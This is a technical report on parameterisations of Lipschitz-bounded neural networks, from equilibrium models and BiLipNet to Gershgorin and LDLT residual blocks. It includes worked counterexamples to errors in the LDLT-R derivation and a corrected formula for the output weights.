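*Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2020) introduced a direct parameterisation for a strict version of this condition. The parameterisation leaves Λ, G, U and a positive definite matrix R free, then solves for a W that makes the left-hand side equal 2R. W also contains a free antisymmetric term, which cancels in the condition. This works because W can have any entries in an equilibrium network, whereas a feed-forward network needs zeros on and above the diagonal of W.

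Havens, Araujo and colleagues (2023) show in *Exploiting Connections between Lipschitz Structures for Certifiably Robust Deep Equilibrium Models* that networks of CPL, SLL, AOL or sandwich layers are all special cases of this family, with the same L. They relax the strict inequality to include these networks. For SLL, they also carry x in linear neurons, but the ReLU neurons take the carried copy as input instead of x. In x − 2ReLU(x), any slope below 1 in the copy then shrinks both terms together, so the bound stays at 1.

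This parameterisation also covers networks that are not residual. Once training changes the free parameters, W generally stops being lower triangular, and the network needs an iterative solver for each input. Sato and Iiduka's *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* describes computation time and the lack of a convergence guarantee as problems of equilibrium models in general. Converting a convolutional SLL network also requires filters as large as the image, so Havens and colleagues used small networks. Fine-tuning a converted SLL network raised its CRA on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 only from 55.5% to 56.2%.

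### BiLipNet

Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2024), in *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks*, adapt the sandwich factorisation to a residual layer with several hidden layers. Every hidden layer reads the input and contributes directly to the output:

z_k = σ(W_kz_(k-1) + U_kx + b_k), y = μx + Σ_k Y_kz_k + b_y.

The layer has Lipschitz bound ν and is also strongly monotone, which means that ΔyᵀΔx ≥ μ‖Δx‖² for a chosen μ > 0. It therefore never shrinks a distance to less than μ times its original size, and it has an inverse. With W, U and Y now denoting the matrices for all hidden layers together, both properties hold if

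Y = UᵀΛ and 2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ ⪰ (2/(ν − μ)) YᵀY.

Tying Y to U makes the terms containing Δx form a complete square, which leaves a condition on the hidden layers alone. Its left-hand side is block-tridiagonal, so the sandwich factorisation applies, and one more Cayley transform handles the term with Y. The resulting parameterisation is complete for this condition.

Monotonicity restricts the functions one layer can compute. With μ = 0.5 and ν = 1, a layer can compute 0.5x + 0.5ReLU(x), but no layer with μ > 0 can compute x − ReLU(x), which is flat for positive x. BiLipNet places orthogonal layers between the monotone ones, so the whole network need not be monotone. Its upper and lower bounds are the products of the layers' ν and μ values, respectively. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report 84.5% clean accuracy for BiLipNet and 62.7% for a network that limits its residual branches by spectral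 norm. The residual parts of both networks have the same upper and lower bounds.

The condition also excludes the standard residual block with two or more hidden layers. In that block, only the first hidden layer takes x as input and only the last contributes directly to the output, so Y_1 = 0. Since Y_1 = U_1ᵀΛ_1, U_1 must also be zero, and the branch receives no input.

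## Blocks with several hidden layers, bounded by Gershgorin circles

None of the layers described so far is a standard residual block with two or more hidden layers. In *L-Lipschitz Gershgorin ResNet Network*, Juston and colleagues tried to parameterise this block for any number of hidden layers. They found no usable formula for the eigenvalues of the block's LMI matrix M, so they used the Gershgorin circle theorem to bound them. Weights within the resulting bounds satisfy the LMI, but the networks they trained could only produce straight lines.

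### Gershgorin's theorem

Each row of a square matrix defines a disc centred at the row's diagonal entry, with radius equal to the sum of the absolute values of the other entries. By Gershgorin's theorem, every eigenvalue lies in at least one of these discs. A symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues, so the discs reduce to intervals. If the diagonal entry plus the radius is at most zero in every row, no eigenvalue is positive and the matrix is negative semidefinite.

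For example, the matrix with rows (−3, 1) and (1, −2) has Gershgorin intervals from −4 to −2 and from −3 to −1. Its eigenvalues, about −3.62 and −1.38, each lie in one of these intervals.

The test can reject matrices that are negative semidefinite. The matrix with rows (−4, 2) and (2, −1) has eigenvalues −5 and 0, but the test rejects it because the interval for its second row runs from −3 to 1. The radius depends only on the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries, so changing both 2s to −2s would not change the result.

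### The limits for ReLU

Juston and colleagues take A and B to be diagonal, with entries a_i and b_i, so the last hidden layer has as many neurons as the block has inputs. For a hidden neuron i, let λ_i be its multiplier and r_i the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights, which form one row of C_j.

In the last hidden layer, the row of M for neuron i has the diagonal entry b_i² − 2λ_i. Its other entries are a_ib_i and the incoming weights times λ_i. The test therefore requires

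b_i² + |a_ib_i| + λ_ir_i ≤ 2λ_i.

If b_i is not zero, this can hold only if r_i is below 2, and the multiplier must satisfy

λ_i ≥ (b_i² + |a_ib_i|) / (2 − r_i).

In the earlier hidden layers, the diagonal entry is −2λ_i, and the row contains both the incoming and the outgoing weights of neuron i. If c_ki is its weight into neuron k of the next layer, then r_i must again be below 2, and

λ_i ≥ Σ_k λ_k|c_ki| / (2 − r_i).

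The rows for the block's inputs give the last condition,

a_i² + |a_ib_i| + Σ_k λ_k|c_ki| ≤ L²,

where the sum runs over the d_1 neurons of the first hidden layer. Juston and colleagues give each neuron an equal share of what the first two terms leave, which limits every entry of C_1:

|c_ki| ≤ (L² − a_i² − |a_ib_i|) / (d_1λ_k).

Each multiplier depends on those of the next layer, so the network computes them in a backward pass before it processes any input. The first hidden layer presents a circular problem, because the limit on C_1 depends on the multipliers and the multipliers depend on the row sums of C_1. An extra limit of r_i ≤ 1 in that layer solves it. The denominator 2 − r_i is then at least 1, so the numerator alone is a large enough multiplier. (The paper prints the last inequality of this step the wrong way round, but the resulting multiplier is valid.)

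Other activations have similar limits. For GELU, the limit on C_1 is about 63% of the ReLU limit at the same multipliers.

### Strong skip paths and wide layers

If a_i = L, the numerator of the limit on C_1 becomes −L|b_i|. The numerator cannot be negative, so b_i must be zero. This makes the numerator zero, so every weight from input i into the first hidden layer must also be zero. If every a_i equals L, the block can only compute Lx. The paper keeps a_i strictly below L, but the weights must still shrink as a_i approaches L.

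Widening the first hidden layer also shrinks the permitted entries of C_1 if the multipliers stay the same. With L = 1 and a_i = b_i = 0.5, the numerator is 0.5. If all multipliers are 1, the entries can then be at most 0.05 with ten neurons and 0.005 with a hundred. Smaller multipliers can offset this, but they require smaller weights in the next layer.

The later layers also become more restricted as they widen. For a neuron with d incoming weights, Juston and colleagues set each weight to (2/d) tanh(p), where p is an unconstrained number, which guarantees that r_i is below 2. With d = 100, every weight is smaller than 0.02. The identity matrix meets the limit because its row sums are 1, but this formula cannot produce it in a layer with two or more neurons. The gradients also shrink in proportion to 1/d, which Juston and colleagues identify as a possible problem for large and deep networks.

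A block can meet these limits and still be nonlinear. For example, a block with two hidden layers of one neuron each meets every limit and computes ReLU(x) when L = 1, a = 0, b = 1 and all weights and multipliers equal 1.

### How much the LMI and the row sums each lose

Some of the restriction comes from the LMI, which also forces B to be zero in these blocks when the skip path is the identity and L = 1. In a later paper, Juston and colleagues show that, for ReLU, the exact condition on the first block of M is that the spectral norm of A is at most L. The requirement that a_i be at most L therefore comes from the LMI rather than from Gershgorin's theorem.

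The additional loss from the row sums follows from a short argument original to this report. For ReLU, replacing every weight in A, B and the C_j by its absolute value changes no diagonal entry of M and no row sum, so the new block meets the same limits and has the same bound L. Nothing cancels in the new block, and when all its ReLUs are active, it multiplies changes in its input by the matrix |A| + |B||C_n|…|C_1|, where the bars apply to each entry. The spectral norm of this matrix is therefore at most L.

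With one neuron per layer, this means |a| + |b c_n…c_1| ≤ L, which is the condition the triangle inequality gives. Using row sums therefore loses the LMI's main advantage over norm-based bounds.

The block ax − g ReLU(ReLU(x)) shows the two losses separately. Its slope for positive x is a − g, so at L = 1 the true upper limit on g is 1 + a. The LMI limit, found by rescaling the earlier bound for x − β ReLU(ReLU(x)), is 4a(1 − a²) for a between 0.5 and 1. The row sums allow g only up to 1 − a.

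| Skip weight a | Largest g with true constant 1 | Largest g under the LMI | Largest g under the row sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.15 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.68 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.079 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

At a = 0.5, the row sums cause the whole loss. Near a = 1, the LMI causes most of it, but the row sums still reduce the permitted branch to about an eighth of what the LMI allows. If the branch reinforces the skip path instead, the true limit is also 1 − a, so neither step loses anything.

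In wider layers, the row sums also don't account for cancellation between neurons. For example, a 16-by-16 matrix can have perpendicular rows with every entry equal to 1/4 or −1/4. Its spectral norm is 1, so it never increases a distance, but the absolute values in each row sum to 4, twice the limit.

### Why row sums work better in SLL

SLL also uses Gershgorin's theorem, but only to find a diagonal matrix T with WᵀW ⪯ T. Every W has such a T, so the row sums do not restrict W. If the row sums make T larger than necessary, the branch is weaker than it needs to be.

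The skip path does not enter these row sums. With one hidden layer, AᵀB and C_1ᵀΛ_1 cancel before SLL takes absolute values, so SLL can certify x − 2ReLU(x) at its true Lipschitz constant of 1. With two or more hidden layers, these terms lie in different columns of M, so both add to the radius. When the same function is written with two hidden layers, as x − 2ReLU(ReLU(x)), the best LMI bound is about 1.41 and the best row-sum bound is 3.

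If the 16-by-16 matrix above were the W of an SLL block, the row sums of WᵀW would give an exact bound, because W's columns are perpendicular and WᵀW is therefore diagonal. But Araujo and colleagues warn that this kind of test may be too conservative, because many positive semidefinite matrices fail it.

### The sine experiment

Juston and colleagues tested their network only on fitting y = ½ sin x for x between −2π and 2π. This function has a Lipschitz constant of ½, so they expected that the network could learn it. They trained with the mean squared error and varied the optimiser, activation, learning rate, and number and size of hidden layers. They did not use batch normalisation, because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on the data, which makes its Lipschitz constant hard to control.

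The network's output looked like a straight line in every case. The best possible line has a slope of about −0.038 and a mean squared error of 0.106, compared with 0.125 for a constant output of zero. (The paper gives the best line's error as ½ − 3/(4π²), or about 0.424, because it uses sin x instead of ½ sin x in this calculation.)

Juston and colleagues traced the problem to very large multipliers in the first hidden layer, which forced C_1 to be very small. For example, suppose a branch has two hidden layers and one neuron per layer, with L = 1 and a = b = 0.5. If the second hidden layer's weight is 1, both multipliers can be 0.5 and the first weight can be as large as 1, so the branch can add up to 0.5 to the slope. If training raises the second weight to 1.9, the second multiplier rises to 5 because 2 − r_i falls to 0.1. The first multiplier then rises to 9.5, which limits the first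 weight to about 0.053 and the branch's contribution to 0.05, a tenth of its previous limit. In deeper branches, these factors multiply from layer to layer.

The eigenvalues of M suggest that the multipliers were already huge before training. With randomly initialised parameters, some eigenvalues were as low as −10¹¹. For ReLU, the limits keep the eigenvalues from the hidden layers' rows above −4 times the largest multiplier, so at least one multiplier must have been 25 billion or more.

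The row sums also make this target harder than its Lipschitz constant suggests. For a ReLU network with one input and one output, the limits ensure that the absolute values of the steepest slopes on each stretch where the output rises or falls sum to at most L. The proof uses the total variation of the slope, which is the sum of the absolute changes in slope from left to right, counting the slope as zero at both ends. This total is 2 for the function x. The total for a sum of functions is at most the sum of their totals, multiplying a function by a weight multiplies its total by the weight's absolute value, and ReLU never increases the total. The argument with absolute weights then bounds the output's total by 2L, and each stretch contributes at least twice the absolute value of its steepest slope.

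On this interval, ½ sin x has five such stretches, each with a steepest slope of ½. A ReLU network within the limits can match it only if L is at least 2.5, regardless of width or depth.

At L = 1, however, the limits still allow a flattened wave. A block with a = 0, b = 1, eight neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second can produce a function whose slope alternates between 1/8 and −1/8, changing sign at the sine's peaks and troughs. With a suitable constant added to the output, its mean squared error is about 0.058, just over half that of the best straight line. The paper's formulas can come arbitrarily close to these weights, so the limits alone do not explain why every trained network produced a straight line. Gradient descent must also have failed to find the better solutions.

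## Blocks with several hidden layers, parameterised by block LDLᵀ factorisation

Row sums give only a coarse estimate of the eigenvalues of M, so Juston and colleagues replaced them with an exact factorisation of the matrix in their next paper, *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (December 2025). They build weights that give every factor the required sign. This works for feed-forward networks, but the printed derivation for residual blocks omits a term, and the resulting blocks can exceed their Lipschitz bound by up to 25%.

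### Factorising the matrix

The LMI requires −M ⪰ 0. A block LDLᵀ factorisation writes −M as GDGᵀ, where D is block diagonal with blocks D_j, and G is lower triangular with identity blocks on its diagonal. (G is usually written L, but L already denotes the Lipschitz bound.) Then zᵀ(−M)z equals Σ_j y_jᵀD_jy_j, where y = Gᵀz. Since G is invertible, the y_j can take any values, so −M ⪰ 0 holds exactly when no D_j has a negative eigenvalue.

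For example, the matrix with rows (−4, 2) and (2, −1) is negative semidefinite but failed the Gershgorin test. Its negative has D_1 = 4 and D_2 = 1 − 2²/4 = 0, so the factorisation accepts it.

Juston and colleagues set every multiplier Λ_j to the identity and assume activation slopes in [0, 1]. For n hidden layers, the first n blocks are then

D_1 = L²I − AᵀA,

D_(j+1) = 2I − C_jD_j⁻¹C_jᵀ for j = 1, …, n − 1.

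Each block depends only on the previous block and one weight matrix. ECLipsE uses the same recursion, up to a change of scale, to bound the Lipschitz constants of trained feed-forward networks.

The corner entry AᵀB, which couples Δx and Δw_n, makes the last block more complicated. Eliminating Δx from the quadratic form replaces this coupling with one between Δw_1 and Δw_n, eliminating Δw_1 replaces that with one between Δw_2 and Δw_n, and so on. The final step adds the resulting term to the entry that already contains C_n.

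### Building the weights in turn

Keeping the blocks positive semidefinite amounts to limiting a spectral norm at each step. Juston and colleagues meet these limits with the formula

Ŵ = W(αI + WᵀW)^(−1/2),

where W is any matrix and α any positive number. A singular value s of W becomes s/√(α + s²), so Ŵ always has a spectral norm below 1. With α = 1, a singular value of 1 becomes 0.71 and a singular value of 7 becomes 0.99.

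The first block then gives A = LŴ_A, and the following ones give

C_j = √2 Ŵ_jD_j^(1/2) for j = 1, …, n.

With these weights the blocks simplify to D_1 = L²(I − Ŵ_AᵀŴ_A) and D_(j+1) = 2(I − Ŵ_jŴ_jᵀ). From the second hidden layer on, this means

C_j = 2Ŵ_j(I − Ŵ_(j-1)Ŵ_(j-1)ᵀ)^(1/2).

If Ŵ_(j-1) is close to its limit in some direction, C_j must be small in that direction. Width alone imposes no penalty, unlike in the Gershgorin version. With α = 1, setting W_j and W_(j-1) to the identity makes C_j the identity in a layer of any size.

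The output matrix B comes last. The paper requires

BᵀPB ⪯ 2I − C_nD_n⁻¹C_nᵀ,

P = I + A(Γ_1D_1⁻¹Γ_1ᵀ + … + Γ_nD_n⁻¹Γ_nᵀ)Aᵀ,

where Γ_1 = I and Γ_(j+1) = Γ_jD_j⁻¹C_jᵀ. The matrices Γ_j describe how elimination carries the skip path's link from layer to layer. The formula

B = P^(−1/2)Ŵ_B(2I − C_nD_n⁻¹C_nᵀ)^(1/2)

satisfies this condition for every W_B. Gradient descent can therefore adjust W_A, W_1, …, W_n and W_B freely. Juston and colleagues call the resulting residual network LDLT-R.

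### The missing cross term

The condition on B is not the one that the LMI imposes. In the last row of G, the entry for the second-to-last variable is −(BᵀAΓ_n + C_n)D_n⁻¹, as the paper's Lemma 5 correctly states. The last diagonal block must therefore subtract

(BᵀAΓ_n + C_n)D_n⁻¹(BᵀAΓ_n + C_n)ᵀ.

Lemma 6 squares the two terms separately and drops their product. With K = AΓ_nD_n⁻¹C_nᵀ, the correct block is

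D_(n+1) = 2I − C_nD_n⁻¹C_nᵀ − BᵀPB − BᵀK − KᵀB,

and the paper omits the last two terms.

An original calculation with one neuron per layer shows that the omission breaks the guarantee. Take two hidden layers of ReLUs without biases, L = 1, every α = 1, W_A = W_1 = W_2 = 1 and W_B = 2. The paper's formulas give:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Skip path | A = 0.707, D_1 = 0.5 |
| First hidden layer | C_1 = 0.707, D_2 = 1 |
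| Second hidden layer | C_2 = 1, 2 − C_2²/D_2 = 1 |
| Output | P = 3, B = 0.516 |

For positive x, both ReLUs are active and the slope is A + BC_2C_1 = 0.707 + 0.365 = 1.072, which exceeds the claimed bound of 1. The printed last block is 1 − 3 × 0.267 = 0.2, which appears to satisfy the condition, but the missing terms subtract another 1.033, so the true value is about −0.83. No other multipliers could make the certificate valid, because the block stretches distances between positive inputs by a factor of 1.072, enough for ten copies in a row to double every positive input.

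The printed condition contains B only in the product BᵀPB, so replacing B with −B changes nothing. But the LMI distinguishes a branch that reinforces the skip path from one that cancels part of it. With A, C_1 and C_2 fixed at the values above, the conditions at L = 1 permit these ranges:

| Condition | B | Slope for positive x |
|---|---|---|
| Printed formula | −0.58 to 0.58 | 0.30 to 1.12 |
| LMI with both multipliers equal to 1 | −1 to 0.33 | 0 to 0.94 |
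| LMI with the best multipliers | −2 to 0.41 | −0.71 to 1 |
| True Lipschitz constant of at most 1 | −2.41 to 0.41 | −1 to 1 |

The printed formula therefore admits blocks that violate the bound and excludes many that satisfy it.

By 20 January 2026, Juston and colleagues had posted only one version of the paper, dated 5 December 2025, and it contains the error. The counterexample applies to the printed formulas, and the code in their DeepLipschitzResNet repository could differ from them. They have also published trained LDLT-R weights on Hugging Face, so anyone can test a trained block directly by inserting its weights into M and solving for the smallest L that satisfies the LMI.

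### The size of the violation

Every block that satisfies the printed condition still has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.25L, whatever its width and depth. The proof below is also original. It takes L = 1, since other values only rescale the input.

The first term in P gives P ⪰ I + AD_1⁻¹Aᵀ = (I − AAᵀ)⁻¹. We can therefore write the change in the branch's output as

BΔw_n = (I − AAᵀ)^(1/2)u.

The vector u is itself the output change of a feed-forward network with the same hidden layers. That network has no skip path and therefore no cross term, so the LMI argument applies to it and proves

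‖u‖² ≤ ‖Δx‖² − ‖AΔx‖².

Now let Δx have length 1, let v be the unit vector in the direction of Δy, and let t = vᵀAΔx. Neither ‖AΔx‖ nor ‖Aᵀv‖ can be smaller than |t|. The length of Δy is then

vᵀΔy ≤ t + √(1 − ‖Aᵀv‖²) √(1 − ‖AΔx‖²) ≤ t + 1 − t²,

and the right-hand side is never larger than 1.25, its value at t = 0.5.

The printed formulas can come arbitrarily close to this limit with one hidden layer of one neuron, but reach at most about 1.19 with two such layers.

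The certificates for a network with a single LDLT-R block therefore remain valid if we divide every radius by 1.25. An image certified at 36/255 would then have a proven radius of 28.8/255. The corrections multiply across stacked blocks, so the divisor for four blocks could reach 1.25⁴, or about 2.4. Juston and colleagues use the uncorrected bound for the certified accuracies they report for LDLT-R on tabular data.

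By the same argument, if the skip path is A = aI and L = 1, the branch's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 − a². At a = 0.9 this bound is 0.19, while the true limit is 0.1 for a branch that reinforces the skip path and 1.9 for one that cancels it.

### A correct formula for B

Completing the square repairs the derivation without excluding any valid B. The correct last block is positive semidefinite exactly when

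(B + P⁻¹K)ᵀP(B + P⁻¹K) ⪯ H, with H = 2I − C_nD_n⁻¹C_nᵀ + KᵀP⁻¹K.

This has the same form as the paper's condition, so the same technique solves it:

B = −P⁻¹K + P^(−1/2)Ŵ_BH^(1/2).

In the example, K = 1, P = 3 and H = 4/3, which gives B = −1/3 + (2/3)Ŵ_B. Since Ŵ_B lies between −1 and 1, B can take any value strictly between −1 and 1/3, as the LMI allows. Setting W_B = 2 now gives B = 0.263 and a slope of 0.893.

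The repair requires little extra computation. The paper's algorithm for P already computes Γ_(n+1) = Γ_nD_n⁻¹C_nᵀ but does not use it, and multiplying it by A gives K. The new steps are solving a linear system with P and taking the square root of H, a matrix with one row for each neuron in the last hidden layer. The repair also changes the starting point of training, because setting W_B to zero now gives B = −P⁻¹K instead of switching the branch off. In the example, the branch initially cancels a third of the skip path's slope of 0.707.

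The triangle inequality is a simpler fallback, which Luo and colleagues use in their bound for residual modules. It requires no factorisation, and in the example it gives the exact constant, 0.707 + 0.365.

### Cholesky factors

The formulas contain many matrix square roots. Computing one through eigenvalues takes about (8/3)n³ operations for an n-by-n matrix. Juston and colleagues replace each symmetric square root with a Cholesky factor, an upper triangular matrix R with RᵀR equal to the original matrix. Computing R takes about n³/3 operations. At n = 512, this reduces the count from about 360 million to 45 million. The matrix Ŵ becomes WR⁻¹, where RᵀR = αI + WᵀW.

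Using triangular factors does not reduce the range of possible weights. Juston and colleagues argue this by holding R fixed while W varies, but R depends on W. A direct argument avoids this problem. For any matrix X with spectral norm below 1, I − XᵀX has a Cholesky factor, which determines an R and a W with X = WR⁻¹. Both versions therefore produce every matrix with spectral norm below 1.

The eightfold saving applies only to the square roots. Multiplying two 512-by-512 matrices takes about 270 million operations, six times as many as a Cholesky factorisation. If the input is also 512 wide, computing P requires several such products per hidden layer. Training repeats this work at every step. After training, the weights A, C_j and B are fixed, so the network runs like any other residual network.

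Juston and colleagues also warn that deep residual versions are numerically unstable without more robust Cholesky routines. One likely reason is that P contains products of the inverses D_j⁻¹, and D_j becomes nearly singular when a layer approaches its limit. For convolutions, they propose applying the formulas to each spatial frequency after a Fourier transform, but they say that training this way on image sets such as CIFAR-10 takes a prohibitive amount of computation.

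Lemma 21 builds R_j from W_jW_jᵀ, but the factor directly after W_j has to come from W_jᵀW_j. If a layer has different numbers of inputs and outputs, the dimensions in the printed version don't match. If the layer is square, the printed version runs but gives no bound. For example, for W with rows (0, 10) and (0, 0) and α = 1, it produces a matrix whose spectral norm is 10, when it should be below 1.

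A follow-up paper contains a different error in the same formula, with RRᵀ in place of RᵀR. For W = (10, 10) and α = 1, the resulting norm is about 9.3. This mistake is easy to make in code because numerical libraries often return the lower triangular factor.

### The largest eigenvalue in Lemma 22

The paper gives two Cholesky formulas for B. Both are meant to satisfy BᵀPB ⪯ Q, where Q = 2I − C_nD_n⁻¹C_nᵀ. Lemma 22 multiplies B by a single number c, the square root of Q's largest eigenvalue, which guarantees BᵀPB ⪯ c²I. But Q ⪯ c²I, so this bound implies BᵀPB ⪯ Q only when all the eigenvalues of Q are equal, as in a layer with one neuron. Using the smallest eigenvalue instead would guarantee BᵀPB ⪯ Q.

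The error does not depend on the missing cross term, since it also occurs in a network without a skip path. Let A = 0, L = 1 and α = 1, with one hidden layer of two ReLUs, W_1 diagonal with entries 3 and 0, and W_B three times the identity. The first neuron's input weight is then 1.34. Q has entries 0.2 and 2, so Lemma 22 uses c = √2 and gives this neuron an output weight of 1.34 too. The network's slope in the first coordinate is therefore 1.34² = 1.8, which exceeds the claimed bound of 1. The bound of 1.25L does not cover this case, because the weights violate even the printed condition on B.

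Lemma 23 multiplies B by a Cholesky factor of Q instead of by a number, which gives the first neuron an output weight of 0.42 and a slope of 0.57. Its proof of the printed condition is correct, so the lemma gives a valid bound for blocks without a skip path, but the condition still lacks the cross term needed for blocks with one. The radius correction of 1.25 therefore applies to a network that uses Lemma 23 with correct Cholesky factors, but not to one that uses Lemma 22.

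### The feed-forward version

LDLT-L is the version without a skip path. Juston and colleagues obtain it by setting A = 0 and B = I, so that the network's output is the last hidden layer itself. The matrix K contains A as a factor, so the cross term vanishes and the error in Lemma 6 has no effect. The conditions become

C_jD_j⁻¹C_jᵀ ⪯ 2I for j < n, and C_nD_n⁻¹C_nᵀ ⪯ I,

with D_1 = L²I. With a single layer, this reduces to a matrix whose spectral norm is below L.

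| | LDLT-L | LDLT-R |
|---|---|---|
| Skip path | None | A = LŴ_A |
| First block D_1 | L²I | L²I − AᵀA |
| Output | Last hidden layer | Ax + Bw_n |
| Recursive matrix P | Not needed | Needed for B |
| Claimed bound L | Holds | Can fail by up to 25% |

The last row assumes the symmetric square roots or correctly ordered Cholesky factors, and Lemma 23 where B uses Cholesky factors.

Apart from the first and last layers, LDLT-L closely resembles the sandwich construction. Setting every Ψ_j to the identity and Q_j to Ŵ_j in Wang and Manchester's formula for C_j gives the LDLT-L weights, up to an orthogonal matrix between Ŵ_j and the square root. The two methods mainly differ in how they bound matrix norms. Wang and Manchester use a Cayley transform, which can produce a matrix with norm exactly 1, while the norm of Ŵ is always below 1.

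Another difference is that, in their experiments, Juston and colleagues add a separate normalised linear layer after the last activation. If that layer has a norm of at most 1, the combined bound is again a product, here of the bound on the preceding layers and the norm of the final layer. At L = 1, LDLT-L with such a final layer therefore cannot produce the one-hidden-layer network for |x|, whose two norms multiply to at least 2. Including the final layer as B in the factorisation, still with A = 0, would remove this limitation.

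Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network Weight Parameterization Initialization*, measured how much the formula for Ŵ reduces the variance of a signal before training. They drew the entries of W at random and used inputs with variance 1. When the entries had a standard deviation of 1/√n, for a layer with n inputs, the output variance was 0.41, and with 10/√n it was 0.9. The output variance cannot reach 1 because the norm of Ŵ is always below 1. In a test on data for detecting Higgs bosons, however, the usual smaller initialisation performed better.

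The full LDLT-L formula suggests an explanation. From the second layer on, C_j also contains the factor (I − Ŵ_(j-1)Ŵ_(j-1)ᵀ)^(1/2), which shrinks as Ŵ_(j-1) approaches its limit. For very wide square layers with linear activations, an original calculation using the known eigenvalue distribution of random matrices finds that each inner layer reduces the variance to about 68% of its previous value with initialisation at 1/√n, and to about 18% at 10/√n. The larger initialisation therefore preserves more of the signal in a single Ŵ but less in a deep LDLT-L network.

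### Does the parameterisation match the LMI?

Juston and colleagues claim that their formulas produce exactly the weights that satisfy the LMI, except for a set of degenerate cases with volume zero. This is false for LDLT-R. In the example above, every B between 0.41 and 0.58 meets the printed condition but violates the true bound, and every B between −1 and −0.58 satisfies the LMI but does not meet the printed condition. Both ranges have nonzero volume, so the exception does not cover them.

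The degenerate cases also include SLL and CPL blocks, which have an identity skip path (A = I) and L = 1. D_1 is then 0 and has no inverse, so the factorisation cannot start. These blocks therefore lie outside the parameterisation, although Juston and colleagues present it as an extension of SLL to deeper branches. With the corrected B, the formulas could approximate SLL blocks by letting A approach the identity, but with the printed B they cannot, because the bound of 1 − a² on the branch falls to zero.

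The multipliers raise a separate question, because fixing Λ_j = I removes a choice that the LMI normally leaves open. For ReLU, this excludes some weights but no functions. Suppose that weights C_j and B satisfy the LMI with multipliers Λ_j. Multiply the output of every neuron in layer j by the square root of its multiplier, and divide the weights that read this output by the same number. In matrix form, with Λ_0 = I, the new weights are

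Λ_j^(1/2)C_jΛ_(j-1)^(−1/2) and BΛ_n^(−1/2),

with each bias vector b_j multiplied by Λ_j^(1/2). With ReLU, the network still computes the same function, as in the rescaling of SLL blocks. The rescaled weights satisfy the LMI at the same L, now with every multiplier equal to 1.

For example, the network with weight matrices diag(100, 0.01) and then diag(0.01, 100) satisfies the LMI at L = 1. Setting Λ_1 = I excludes it, because no entry of the first matrix can then exceed √2. But the network computes the same function as one in which both matrices are the identity, and the factorisation can approximate the identity matrices as closely as desired. Such rescaling also affects other robustness measures. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* notes that traditional stability checks can predict severe instability for network changes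 known to be harmless.

LDLT-L fixes B = I, so rescaling cannot remove the multipliers of its last layer. Setting them to 1 still loses no generality, because the condition on C_n has 2/λ − 1/λ² on the right-hand side for a last-layer multiplier λ, and this is largest at λ = 1. LDLT-L therefore covers every ReLU function of its form for which some weights satisfy the LMI strictly.

The rescaling argument fails for tanh, because tanh(cz) is not c tanh(z). The function 0.1 tanh(10x) has Lipschitz constant 1, and the LMI proves this with a multiplier of 0.01. With a multiplier of 1, the smallest bound it gives for the same weights is about 7.1. At L = 1 the formulas limit the input weight to less than √2, so a single tanh neuron cannot produce this function. Sigmoid neurons have the same problem.

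Training the multipliers would solve this problem. If Ψ_0 is the identity and every other Ψ_j is a trainable positive diagonal matrix, then replacing C_j with Ψ_j⁻¹C_jΨ_(j-1) and B with BΨ_n gives weights that satisfy the LMI with Λ_j = Ψ_j². This adds almost no computation, and Wang and Manchester already do it in their sandwich layers.

Activations with slopes outside [0, 1] need a new derivation. GELU, SiLU and Mish have slopes below 0 and above 1, and SELU's slope reaches about 1.76. Juston and colleagues list these intervals and give the general factorisation, but their formulas for A, C_j and B assume [0, 1]. With a negative minimum slope m, each of the first n blocks gains a negative term that contains the next weight matrix C_j, so D_j no longer depends only on the earlier layers and the construction cannot fix it before choosing C_j.

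## Residual networks bounded by operator norms, and errors in the computed bound

Some residual designs restrict each block so that the spectral norms of its matrices are enough to give a useful Lipschitz bound without an LMI. Networks of this kind have reached two billion parameters. Their certificates depend on computing or enforcing those norms correctly, and published software has sometimes failed to do so.

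### LiResNet: a linear branch

For a block x + g(x), the triangle inequality bounds the Lipschitz constant by 1 + K, where K bounds the Lipschitz constant of the branch g. The LiResNet block in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) replaces the branch with a single convolution W and moves the activation, such as MaxMin, after the addition. The skip path and the branch then form one linear map, I + W, whose exact Lipschitz constant is its spectral norm.

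For example, let W be diagonal with entries −0.5 and 0.1. The triangle inequality bounds the norm of I + W by 1 + ‖W‖ = 1.5, but I + W has diagonal entries 0.5 and 1.1, so its norm is only 1.1. Over 20 such blocks, the bounds are about 3,325 and 6.7. If the first entry of W is 0.5 instead, I + W has norm 1.5 and the bounds agree. Like the LMI, the norm of I + W depends on whether the branch cancels part of the skip path or reinforces it.

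Hu and colleagues argue that 1 + ‖W‖ is usually loose because random vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the outputs of the skip path and the branch rarely point the same way. If they were exactly perpendicular and equally long, the block would stretch an input by √2, or about 1.41, instead of 2. But the spectral norm depends on the input direction that the block stretches most, which is not random. For a very large dense W with independent Gaussian entries and spectral norm 1, random-matrix theory gives ‖I + W‖ ≈ 1.76. Training can lower this further, because the loss function penalises a large L.

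A LiResNet block reduces to an ordinary convolution followed by an activation, because adding the identity only adds 1 to the central filter weight that connects each channel to itself. Hu and colleagues argue that the separate skip path still helps during training, because it carries gradients through deep networks. The design has two drawbacks. No skip path carries the input past the activations unchanged, and the bound for the whole network is again a product of norms.

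### BRONet: reflections as orthogonal layers

LiResNet leaves the norm of each block free and measures it. Orthogonal layers fix every singular value at 1, so the product of norms is 1 at any depth and the linear layers never shrink the differences between inputs. A current example is the block reflector layer of BRONet, which Bo-Han Lai and colleagues introduced in 2025. Brau and colleagues give its formula, here with V for the trainable matrix:

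Q = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

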